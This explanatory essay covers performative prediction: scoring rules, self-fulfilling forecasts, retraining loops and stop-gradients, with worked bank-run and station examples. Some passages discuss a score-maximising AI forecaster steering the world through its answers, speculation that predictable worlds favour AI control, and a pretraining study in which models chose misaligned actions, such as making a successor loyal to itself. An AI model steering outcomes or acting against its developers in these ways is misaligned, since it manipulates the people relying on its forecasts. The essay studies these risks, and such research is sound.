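In the newspaper's bank-run example, with its fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, the expected scores are as follows:

| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The best-scoring forecast is a 100% chance of a run. Publishing it raises the true chance to 94.6%, so the forecast is wrong by 5.4 points, but little uncertainty remains about the outcome. The best reassuring forecast is about 3%, and it scores worse because the true chance of a run never falls much below 8%, however low the forecast. In this example, the newspaper can frighten depositors more effectively than it can calm them, so a forecaster that optimizes only for its score will predict a run.

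The logarithmic rule changes this result only slightly. The forecast that scores best under it is about 97%, which leads to a true chance of about 94%. The forecaster is less overconfident, but the bank is hardly any safer.

### How general the result is

These examples use particular rules and readers, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem is much wider. They use a description of proper scoring rules by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery. Every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which the honest report is the only best report, has a bowl-shaped curve *G* whose height at *p* is the expected score for announcing *p* when *p* is the true chance. If the true chance is *q* instead, the expected score for announcing *p* is the height at *q* of the straight line that touches the curve at *p*. This line lies below the curve everywhere except at *p*, so if *q*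 is fixed, the best report is *q* itself.

The bowl shape also explains the appeal of steering. For the quadratic rule, *G*(*p*) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.5 at the bottom, where *p* is one half, and 1 at both ends. An honest forecaster earns more for an easy question than for a hard one, and one with influence can make its question easier. If *g* is the slope of *G*, and *g*′ is the slope of *g*, the slope of the expected score under any smooth rule is

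*g*′(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *f*′(*p*)*g*(*p*).

For the quadratic rule *g*(*p*) is 4*p* − 2 and *g*′(*p*) is 4, which gives the formula used above.

No strictly proper rule removes the problem in every case. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 100%, some influence function has that probability as its only fixed point, yet lets a different forecast score better. The proof starts with an influence function that makes every forecast exactly true. Because *G* is bowl-shaped, some other forecast then scores better than the chosen one. The proof next tilts the function very slightly, so that only the chosen forecast is exactly true. This changes the scores only slightly, so the other forecast still scores better, although it is now false.

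The paper also shows that such cases are typical. If we draw a smooth influence function at random from a distribution that does not favour any exact combination of value and slope, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 100% is performatively optimal. The accuracy term vanishes at a fixed point, so the score can peak there only if *f*′(*p*)*g*(*p*) is also zero. This requires either that the forecast has no influence at exactly that point, or that the fixed point lies exactly at the bottom of the bowl, which is 50% for the quadratic rule. A random smooth curve has zero probability of having a fixed point that meets either condition.

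The theorem doesn't apply when the influence function is flat everywhere, as it is for a forecast about a comet, so it doesn't imply that most forecasts are dishonest. It also excludes forecasts of certainty. If announcing 100% makes an event certain, that forecast can be both true and optimal. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which may be negligible when the influence is weak.

### How large the error can be

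When the best forecast is strictly between 0 and 100%, the slope of the score there is zero, and rearranging the formula gives the error exactly:

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)*g*(*p*)/*g*′(*p*).

The error is the strength of the influence multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the rule. For the quadratic rule, that quantity is the forecast's distance from 50%. In the village example, the error is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, the gap between the forecast of 85% and the true chance of 74.5%. If changing the forecast by one point never moves the true chance by more than *L* points, the error can't exceed *L*/2 under the quadratic rule or about 0.22*L* under the logarithmic rule, so a forecaster with little influence reports a number close to the true chance.

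The distance from the best forecast to the fixed point can be larger than the error. If *L* is below 1, this distance is at most the error divided by 1 − *L*, because the true chance changes less than the forecast does. In the village, this limit is 0.105/0.7 = 0.15, which equals the distance between 85% and 70%.

The limit becomes useless as *L* approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with an influence function that starts at 2.4% for a forecast of zero, rises by 0.97 points for each point in the forecast until the forecast reaches 80%, and then stays flat. The only fixed point is 80%. But a forecaster under the quadratic rule does best by announcing 0%, after which the true chance is only 2.4%. Its forecasts would look very accurate on the record, even though they are 80 points below the only fully honest one.

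### Can a better rule make the forecaster honest?

By the error formula, the error is small if the rule makes *g*/*g*′ small everywhere. For yes-or-no events, a designer can do this by setting *g*(*p*) = e^(*Kp*), where e is about 2.718 and *K* is a constant. Then *g*/*g*′ is 1/*K* for every forecast, and the error is at most *L*/*K*, which the designer can make as small as they like by choosing a large enough *K*.

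The drawback is that the rule penalizes some errors far more than others. Keeping the error within one percentage point when *L* is 0.3 requires *K* to be 30. The penalty for a given misreport is then e¹⁵ times as large when the true chance is 75% as when it is 25%, a ratio of more than three million. Anyone paying a human forecaster on this scale would have to offer an enormous sum for care when the chance is high and almost nothing when it is low. An AI system trained with the rule might learn to predict well only where the penalties are large.

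No rule for yes-or-no events avoids this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a given strength of influence, the stakes must become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks. Their proof considers steeply self-defeating events whose fixed points lie at different places along the scale. To keep the forecaster close to each fixed point, *g* has to grow by a fixed proportion over every short stretch of the scale. A smaller permitted error makes these stretches shorter and more numerous, so the growth compounds more times.

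With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule, even one with extreme stakes, can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence function of a given strength. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty in one outcome. Plotting an honest forecaster's expected score above each point gives a bowl-shaped surface, with contour lines along which the score stays the same.

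The proof constructs a world in which moving the forecast along a contour shifts the true probabilities towards a region with higher scores. The forecast is then wrong, but an error in that direction lowers the forecaster's score only slightly, and the shift in the true probabilities raises it by more. With two outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line, so there is no contour to move along, which is why the exponential rule can succeed in that case.

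The theorem proves that some error is unavoidable, but when the influence is weak, the proven minimum is only about 1.3% of the influence's strength. A rule could therefore be much better than the quadratic rule without contradicting the theorem, although nobody has shown that a practical one exists.

### Errors in randomly generated worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic rule to see what errors are typical. For yes-or-no events whose probability changes linearly with the forecast, the largest errors matched the theoretical limits for slopes up to one half. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, because the best-scoring forecast was often 0 or 100%, and a steeper response brings the true probability closer to the forecast.

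They also generated 1,000 worlds with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they drew a random probability distribution to serve as the true probabilities if the forecaster predicted that outcome with certainty. For any other forecast, the true probabilities were an average of the five distributions, weighted by the forecast. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948.

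The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 from the truth that followed it and 0.152 from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances across all five probabilities, so a forecast that overstates one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven has an error of about 0.1. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138.

The size of the error correlated only moderately with the strength of the influence (0.31). It correlated somewhat more with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities for all five outcomes (0.41). This fits the steering term, which is larger when the forecaster already has a large stake in a particular outcome.

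These averages don't estimate how wrong real forecasters are, because in the random worlds only the forecast determines the probabilities. In the direction where the forecast had the most effect, changing it by 10 points changed the true probabilities by 5 to 6 points on average. Few published forecasts affect events that much, though a central bank's might, and so might those of an AI system that very many people consult. According to the post, small influences could also compound when a system makes many predictions, but the simulations cover only one prediction at a time.

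The forecaster in the model also knows the influence function exactly, whereas a real one would have to learn it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this makes performatively optimal predictions much harder to find than fixed points. A forecaster can confirm that a forecast is a fixed point by announcing it and seeing whether it is correct, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing what would have followed every other announcement.

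The toy model shows that a forecaster with perfect knowledge, a proper scoring rule and an honest answer available can still do better by misreporting. It can't show that any existing system does so, because it assumes a forecaster that searches over its possible announcements and takes their effects into account. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* concludes that an oracle, an AI system designed only to answer questions, would behave like an agent under these incentives, since it would try to shape the world through its answers. That conclusion holds for an oracle that conducts this search, but training a system with a proper scoring rule isn't enough to establish it. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that training which leaves out the steering term favours fixed points instead.

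### Why honesty is still not enough

Even if someone found a way to confine the newspaper's forecaster to fixed points, it would have no reason to prefer the forecast that probably saves the bank. Under the quadratic rule, 60% scores 0.52 while 10% and 90% both score 0.82, so the forecaster would reject 60% and be indifferent between the other two. If the upper fixed point were 91%, the forecaster would choose it, because the bank's failure after a 91% forecast would be slightly more predictable than its survival after a 10% forecast.

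Because of the bowl shape, the fixed point farthest from 50% always scores best under any rule that treats the two outcomes alike. The shape also means that, with more than two outcomes, a fixed point that is a mixture of other fixed points can never score best among them. The scores differ in these ways even though every forecast being compared is honest.

A designer can choose whether a scoring rule favours high or low probabilities. The exponential rule described above keeps the forecaster close to honesty, but it gives honest forecasts higher scores when the event is more probable, so in the bank example it would select a forecast near 90%. Exchanging the two outcomes in the rule would make it select one near 10%. This is useful if the designer knows in advance which outcome is better and whether a good fixed point exists. But the designer is then using the rule to influence events, not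 just to measure accuracy.

Predictable outcomes needn't be good ones, which is reason enough to worry about a forecaster scored on a single question. Perdomo likewise concludes that accurate predictions of social events are often undesirable. The post goes further, arguing that the most predictable worlds are ones in which humans are more likely to be dead or under the control of an AI system with the wrong goals. The model doesn't imply this, because a forecaster scored on one bank gains only by making that bank's fate predictable, and can leave the rest of the world as uncertain as before. The argument has more force for a system scored on a very wide range of questions, especially if it can affect the answers.

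### Paying only for accuracy

A reader of the 2022 post asked whether some rule could give every honest forecast the same expected score, whether the event is nearly certain or a coin toss. The forecaster would then gain nothing from an event being more predictable. The reader suspected that this might require scoring forecasts in batches. No strictly proper rule can do it for a single outcome, because *G* would have to be flat, and a strictly proper rule requires *G* to be strictly convex.

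Boeken and colleagues found a method that uses several outcomes. They estimate the squared error alone and leave the event's own uncertainty out of the score. If *n* outcomes follow the same forecast *p*, and the event happens in a share *s* of them, the penalty is

(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtracted part corrects for the luck in a small sample. Suppose the forecast is 70% and two outcomes are observed. The penalty is 0.09 if the event happens both times and 0.49 if it happens neither time. If it happens once, the penalty is −0.21, which is a reward. When the true chance is 70%, these cases have probabilities of 49%, 9% and 42%, so the expected penalty is zero. In general, the expected penalty for a forecast *p* is (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is the true chance.

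In the village example, a forecast of 85% would therefore have an expected penalty of 0.011 and the honest 70% would have none, so the forecaster would no longer gain by exaggerating. The impossibility theorem for three or more outcomes doesn't apply here, because it concerns rules that score a forecast against a single outcome. The estimate may be very noisy with only two outcomes, but it is right on average, so a forecaster that maximises its expected score still has the right incentive.

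The method needs at least two outcomes that have the same probabilities after the same forecast. A school district could use it by giving one forecast for a group of similar pupils, but a newspaper could not use it to predict whether a particular bank will fail this month, because the month happens only once. The method also doesn't determine which honest answer the forecaster gives. In the bank example, the forecaster would lose its incentive to predict that a run is certain, but it would not gain an incentive to prefer the bank's survival.

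Honest forecasts are harder to guarantee when outcomes are not repeated. Boeken and colleagues extend the negative results to forecasters who state separately what would happen under each possible response, such as an epidemic with and without social distancing. They prove that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees correct answers here, except trivial rules that give the same score whatever happens. In the example they construct, a particular false answer scores better than the correct ones because it leads to a response whose results are easier to predict. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), competition between forecasters can remove this incentive to answer falsely when the forecasts are used to choose among options.

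*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) groups the 2023 results with other cases in which a forecaster has a stake besides its score, and that stake depends on what it reports. In a forecasting competition where only the winner receives a prize, for example, entrants have a reason to make their forecasts more extreme than their beliefs, even when their forecasts can't affect the events. The performative case is harder to correct. A competition's organiser can change the prize, but the newspaper's forecaster gets its stake from the scoring rule itself, as soon as it announces anything other than 50%.

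## Where repeated retraining comes to rest

A newspaper can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without working out how its readers will respond. Suppose a newspaper group publishes the same chance of a run for thousands of similar banks in different towns. At the end of each month, its staff count the share of banks that suffered a run and publish it as the next month's forecast. If depositors respond as in the bank-run example, and each month starts with equally healthy banks, a forecast of *p* produces a share of *f*(*p*), which becomes the next forecast.

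| Updates | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

Every update corrects a real error. A forecast of 50% overstates the danger by 2.4 points, so the staff lower it to 47.6%. The lower figure calms some depositors, which makes it too high as well, and the staff keep correcting it until it reaches 10%. A forecast of 70% understates the danger by 1.8 points, and the same procedure raises it to 90%.

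A forecast of exactly 60% would also be correct, but a group that starts anywhere else never settles there. The slope of *f* at 60% is 1.225, so a forecast slightly off 60% produces a result further from it: 59% leads to 58.8%, and 61% leads to 61.2%. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so each update near that point removes about 60% of the remaining distance. At 90% the slope is 0.64, so each update removes only about 36%, which is why the rise takes longer than the fall.

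The starting forecast therefore determines whether most of the banks survive or most fail, without anyone comparing the two outcomes or choosing between them. A group with records from quiet years might start with a failure forecast of 5% and settle at 10%, while one with records from a banking crisis might start at 65% and settle at 90%.

### Stable models and the condition for reaching one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described such loops in general in the paper that founded the machine-learning study of the subject, also called *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that people generate once the model is in use. If the current model is θ*ₜ*, the developer collects data from *D*(θ*ₜ*) and fits the next one:

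θ*ₜ*₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from *D*(θ*ₜ*).

Repeatedly refitting a model to the outcomes it produces is called repeated risk minimisation, where "risk" means average loss. A model is performatively stable if refitting returns the same model, so that it is still the best fit to the outcomes it produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts of a single event are exactly the fixed points.

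A model can be stable without being performatively optimal, or optimal without being stable, because the test for stability compares the current model with its rivals only on the data that the current model produced, not on the data that the rivals would have produced. In the village shop example, the best-scoring forecast was 85%, but retraining from 50% gives 64%, 68.2% and 69.5%, and settles at 70%, where the forecast matches the probability it produces.

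The main theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. Two models' data distributions differ by at most ε times the distance between their parameters. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters change. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply away from the best model, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below one.

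For a forecast of one event under the quadratic penalty, γ and β are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of *f*. The condition then requires every change in the forecast to move the true chance by a smaller amount, which also guarantees a single fixed point. The village meets this condition, with a slope of 0.3. The bank run doesn't, because its slope reaches about 1.25 between 50% and 60%, so the theorem does not rule out the two resting places in the table.

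Convergence can be very slow near the limit, as *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes. If each round halves the distance to the stable model, seven rounds remove 99% of the original distance. If each round removes only 1% of the remaining distance, the same reduction takes 459 rounds, or 38 years for a firm that retrains monthly.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. In one of their counterexamples, the parameter lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is the parameter times the outcome, where the outcome is a tiny positive multiple of the parameter in use. This loss has no curvature, so the best parameter is always at one end of the range. If the parameter in use is positive, outcomes are positive and retraining picks −1. Outcomes then become negative and retraining picks 1, so it alternates between the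 two forever, however weak the feedback is.

"Performative Prediction" tests its theory on a simulated lender built on real credit records. The lender predicted who would default, and applicants adjusted features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining converged in a few rounds when applicants could change their features only a little, and diverged when they could change them a lot. The simulated applicants followed a formula the researchers chose, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't estimate how real borrowers behave.

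### When feedback is strong

Moving a forecast only part of the way towards the latest result can make it settle where full updates would not. In the invented election used earlier to answer Morgenstern, each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by one and a half points, so forecasts that moved all the way to the latest result missed by more each time. A forecaster who starts at 50% and moves halfway each time goes to 55%, 53.75% and then 54.06%, approaching the correct 54%. In the bank run, partial updates only slow the drift away from 60%, because they move the forecast in the same direction as full updates.

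Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a different approach to strong feedback by assuming that part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. If a video's quality accounts for 2 minutes of viewing and each predicted minute adds another 1.5, a first prediction of 1 minute leads to 3.5 minutes of viewing. Retraining on each result raises this to 7.25 minutes, then 12.9, and so on without limit.

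Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. If the developer adds the square of the prediction to the loss, each new prediction is half the latest viewing time, and the predictions settle at 4 minutes. For a video whose quality is worth 1 minute, they settle at 2 minutes. The platform therefore still ranks the videos by quality, even though its influence is stronger than the signal.

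The settled predictions are wrong, however. When the platform predicts that people will watch the first video for 4 minutes, they watch it for 8. The only correct prediction in this linear model is −4 minutes, which is impossible. Hardt's result is therefore useful for ranking, but it doesn't produce accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues had already rejected such penalties for probability forecasts, because adding one to a proper scoring rule makes the rule improper, even for events that the forecast can't affect.

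A single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) by choosing at random among several models. A learning algorithm has "no regret" if, in the long run, its average loss is no higher than that of the best single model on the same data. They prove that if a developer picks at random among the models such an algorithm has deployed, the mixture is stable on average, however the public responds.

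Their result applies even to the pandemic example, where officials impose social distancing if the forecast is above 50% and thereby prevent the outbreak. A forecaster who refits only to the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 100% and is completely wrong every time. If the forecaster instead starts at 0 and then publishes the average of all outcomes so far, the next forecasts are 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 57%, and they approach 50%. In the long run, no constant forecast would have done better on that record. Each forecast is still far from the truth, because an outbreak always follows a forecast of 50% and never follows one of 57%.

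### What training on observed outcomes leaves out

Most AI systems learn through many small adjustments instead of complete refits. When a model has announced *p* and the outcome is known, the training algorithm calculates how the score would have changed if *p* had been slightly higher and the outcome the same. Under the quadratic score used earlier, the answer is 4(1 − *p*) if the event happened and −4*p* if it didn't. The event happens with probability *f*(*p*), so the average adjustment is proportional to

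4(*f*(*p*) − *p*).

This is the accuracy term from the formula for the score-maximising forecaster. The steering term, 2*f*′(*p*)(2*p* − 1), is missing because the algorithm takes the outcome as a recorded number and has no formula for how depositors or donors would have behaved after a different forecast.

Programmers can create the same effect deliberately with a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant during training so that the learner is not adjusted to change it. With a stop-gradient on *f*(*p*), the village website's prediction moves down from 85% to 70%, because at 85% the accuracy term is −0.42 and no steering term offsets it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this training converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough to that point and the prediction's influence there is weak enough.

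Other common training methods bring the steering term back. A policy-gradient method treats the forecast as an action, tries different forecasts at random, and makes those that scored well more likely. Another method estimates the average score of each possible forecast, then publishes the one with the highest estimate. Both respond to a forecast's whole effect on its score, including the part that comes from changing the world. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that these methods therefore lead to performatively optimal forecasts, which are 85% for the village and 100% for the bank.

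The same outcomes and scoring rule can thus produce either an honest forecaster or a steering one, depending on how the algorithm uses them. Learning to steer may still take a lot of data. In the village, forecasting 85% scores only 0.018 better on average than forecasting 70%, while luck changes a single score by far more. It would take about 6,000 trials of each forecast for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

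### A game whose equilibria are the fixed points

A system that has learned to match its forecasts to its beliefs may face a new problem when it first makes a public forecast, because its beliefs then depend on the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson model this as a game between two parts of the system. One part chooses the forecast *p* to maximise the expected score, taking the believed probability *q* as given, while the other chooses *q* to match *f*(*p*), the true chance after the forecast.

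In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecasting part does best by reporting *q*, and the believing part does best by setting *q* to *f*(*p*). Both conditions hold only if *p* = *q* = *f*(*p*), so the equilibria are exactly the fixed points. In the bank run, a forecast of 100% is not an equilibrium, because once *q* is 94.6% the forecasting part scores better by reporting 94.6%. A forecast of 60% is an equilibrium, even though retraining moves away from it. Finding the consistent answers therefore isn't enough to predict which of them a particular system will reach.

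The result depends on the two parts moving at the same time. If the forecasting part moves first and knows how the believing part will respond, it can take that response into account, and the game leads back to score maximisation.

Treutlein and Hudson also connect honesty with regret, but they use a stricter comparison than Farina and Perdomo. Their imaginary rival sees each forecast before the outcome, knows how the public will respond, and has to predict the outcomes that the original forecaster's announcements produced. They prove, under some technical conditions, that a forecaster has no regret against this rival exactly when the gap between its forecasts and the true chances averages out to zero in the long run. Such a forecaster doesn't have to settle on one answer and could switch between 10% and 90% forever.

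The pandemic forecaster whose forecasts stay around 50% has no regret by Farina and Perdomo's standard but a lot of regret by this one, because a rival who saw each forecast would predict every outbreak perfectly. If the rival's own forecasts could also change the outcomes, as in some other work on performative prediction, only performatively optimal forecasters would have no regret. So we can't infer anything about a learner's honesty from a claim that it has "no regret" unless we know what it is compared with.

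### Control without a search for the outcome

The newspaper group's monthly routine is a control process in Demski's sense. Any search within it only compares how well different models fit existing records, and no step compares a world with few bank runs to one with many.

Like a thermostat, the retraining loop corrects errors without searching, but nobody has set a target for it. It has only a rule for reducing the latest error. It is still an optimising system by Flint's definition, with two basins of attraction that meet at 60%. If the group has settled at 10% and prints 50% by mistake one month, the forecast returns to about 10% within a year. If it prints 65% by mistake, the forecasts and the banks move to the other resting point.

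Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons why a forecaster with a stop-gradient would be safer than one that maximises its score. The stop-gradient forecaster's predictions match its beliefs, so people can base decisions on them, and it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal of its own. They add that a forecaster that can't influence the events would be safer still, and that a trained system may pursue a different objective in new situations than it did in training.

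The bank run example seems at first to support their view. The score-maximising forecaster announces a 100% chance of a run, which makes the actual chance 94.6%. If the retrained forecaster's first forecast is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, its forecasts settle at 10% with probability 0.6 and at 90% with probability 0.4, so the average chance of a run is 42%.

But this advantage disappears if depositors are easier to calm than to frighten. Suppose their response is the mirror image of the original, with fixed points at 10%, 40% and 90%. The score-maximising forecaster then announces 0%, and the chance of a run falls to 5.4%. The retrained forecaster settles at 10% with probability only 0.4, and the average chance of a run is 58%. So retraining is not always better for the bank. The more general argument for retraining is that it does not reward finding new ways to influence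 readers, whereas a score-maximising forecaster gains from every one it finds.

A bad stable point can also be harder to notice than a steering forecaster. The score-maximising newspaper's records would show that it had announced 100% and been right only 94.6% of the time. The records of a newspaper that has settled at 90% contain no such discrepancy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never count against the model.

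The harm can be severe when the forecast guides an irreversible decision. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital model that predicts a high chance of death. Doctors may then withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the death enters the training data as a correct prediction. More data of this kind won't reveal the mistake, because it doesn't show what happens to similar patients who continue treatment.

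### Predictions about AI that become training data

Language models can form a retraining loop too, because text one model writes may become training data for the next. Hardt applies his analysis to training on mixtures of real and generated text. In the simplest case, each new model reproduces its training mixture exactly. If 90% of the mixture comes from the previous model, 35% of any peculiarity in the original model remains after ten rounds, and 1% after 44. If all the text comes from the previous model, nothing corrects the peculiarity. The real text acts as the stable signal, provided it doesn't change in response to the models.

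Human writing about AI may influence models more directly. Web text contains many stories and forecasts in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn to predict such behaviour from AI assistants, and then behave that way when used as one. The AI researcher Alex Turner called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's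 documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then addressed each model as an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents depicted situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios, and the researchers kept the other 1,503 aside to see whether the effects carried over. The models chose the misaligned action, the one that went against the developers' intentions, at these rates:

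| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better test because the added documents had not answered closely matching questions. In that column, documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, while those about badly behaved AI had none. Removing AI discussion also lowered the rate considerably, which suggests that ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about hostile machines, so the model may have answered differently because it knew less about AI. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that optimistic text can improve a model than that gloomy predictions make it worse.

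Some of the benefit lasted through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time in scenarios like those in its documents, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

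These models were far smaller than leading systems, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also measured choices between two written answers, which may differ from what a model does when it can act. The benefit came with a modest drop in general ability, as the models with the optimistic documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests.

The experiment tested only one direction of the loop, from text about AI to a model's behaviour. To complete the loop, that behaviour would have to change what people write, and later models would have to be trained on the new text. This is plausible, since reports of misbehaving AI systems are published, but the study did not measure how strongly writers respond to such behaviour. If they respond strongly, human text about AI is no longer a stable signal in Hardt's sense, and adding more of it would not necessarily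 correct the models.

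## Why ordinary training rarely rewards a predictor for steering

A predictor can lower its penalty by improving its forecast or by steering the outcome towards the forecast, and people who use forecasts want only the first. The loss function, the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, doesn't distinguish between the two, so something else must explain why a predictor would improve its forecast rather than steer the outcome.

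In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that ordinary training has this one-way character without anyone designing it in. Partial agency means optimising through some channels of influence while leaving others unused. A robot that works hard at its task but never interferes with its off switch is another example. The essay suggests that learning processes produce partial agency by default because of how they assign credit, meaning which parts of a system they strengthen after a good result. Demski had previously tended to assume that partial agency would not last, because a system that used every channel should do better and eventually replace one that didn't.

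### A small cost now for a large gain later

In supervised learning, a network learns from questions with recorded answers. After each example, gradient descent changes every weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that example. The calculation treats the question and the recorded answer as fixed, even if the network's earlier outputs helped cause them.

Suppose a model forecasts every morning and evening how crowded a railway station will be. The morning forecast can't affect the morning crowd, because those passengers are already on their way. But if the forecast is alarming enough, many of them will arrange a lift home, making the evening predictably quiet.

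| Morning forecast | Morning loss | Evening loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Exaggerated | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Gradient training discourages exaggerating the morning forecast, even though exaggeration adds 0.1 to the morning's loss and removes 1.0 from the evening's. The morning update compares the forecast with the morning's passenger count and adjusts the weights to make the forecast more moderate. The evening update starts from a record of a quiet station and strengthens whatever led the network to predict a quiet evening. It does not reinforce the exaggerated forecast that caused the quiet.

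In symbols, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the two forecasts and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the two passenger counts. The day's loss is

ℓ₁(*a*₁, *y*₁) + ℓ₂(*a*₂, *y*₂),

where *y*₂ depends on *a*₁. Changing a weight can alter the total by changing *a*₁ in the first term, by changing *a*₂ in the second, or by changing *y*₂ through *a*₁. Training calculates the first two effects and omits the last. The steering term missing from ordinary retraining concerned a forecast's effect on its own outcome, whereas this omission concerns its effect on a later question.

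Demski adds that competition within the network would gradually remove the steering pattern. Some weights may predict a quiet evening after an alarming morning forecast without having contributed to the alarm. They share the credit for the evening prediction but take no penalty for the morning one. Demski compares them to parasites, because they grow at the expense of the weights that exaggerate. Eventually the forecasts no longer alarm anyone, and the easily predicted evenings stop.

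Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on the essay that all this follows from an assumption built into most training, that examples are independent of one another. Demski at first agreed, then noticed that the argument also works for Bayesian prediction, which doesn't need that assumption. A Bayesian predictor averages the forecasts of several hypotheses and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. Suppose a hypothesis that exaggerates starts with 90% of the weight and an honest parasite with 10%. If the loss is logarithmic and the exaggerator's loss is 0.1 higher each day, its weight relative to the parasite's shrinks by about a tenth daily. The weights are equal after 22 days, and after 44 the parasite has 90%. The exaggerator gains no weight for having had the most influence over what commuters heard.

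### Reinforcement learning and the length of an episode

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards over a stretch of time called an episode and makes the actions in a successful episode more likely. If an episode lasts one day, a day with the exaggerated morning forecast has a loss of 0.8 instead of 1.7, so training makes that forecast more likely. Unlike supervised learning, reinforcement learning "can coordinate with itself across time", in Demski's words.

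The contrast depends on what an episode contains. If each forecast is an episode of its own, no credit passes from evening to morning, and the two kinds of training can even coincide. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives an example. A model assigns a probability *p* to each possible answer, picks one answer at random according to those probabilities, and receives the reward *c* − *p*, where *c* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A policy-gradient method multiplies this reward by the slope of log *p*. When we average over the random picks, the result is the sum over all answers of

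(*c* − *p*) × the slope of *p*,

which is exactly half the adjustment that supervised training on the quadratic penalty would make. So knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell whether steering paid. We also need to know which later results counted towards the reward.

Limiting the reward to one step doesn't guarantee that a system will be short-sighted. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories*, a post about why AI systems might look beyond the current episode, said nobody had shown this happening without meta-learning, in which one learning process shapes another. Another reader replied with an experiment in which a simple reinforcement learner looked beyond the current episode without meta-learning.

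### Stop-gradients, myopia and one-way fit

Demski describes the effect in three ways. "Stop-gradient" means that training adjusts the network based on the quality of its answer, but not on the answer's influence on the data. "Myopia" means that the network optimises its present answer without regard to later ones. "Directionality" means that beliefs move towards the world and not the reverse. All three descriptions fit the honest station forecaster, but in other cases only some of them do.

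A newspaper's forecaster might predict with certainty that a bank run will happen, because that forecast has the best expected score. The forecaster is myopic, since it considers only the current question, but its fit is not one-way, because it gains by making depositors behave as predicted. Demski thinks one-way fit does imply myopia about later questions, because a predictor that only ever fits its beliefs to the world would never give up accuracy now to make those questions easier.

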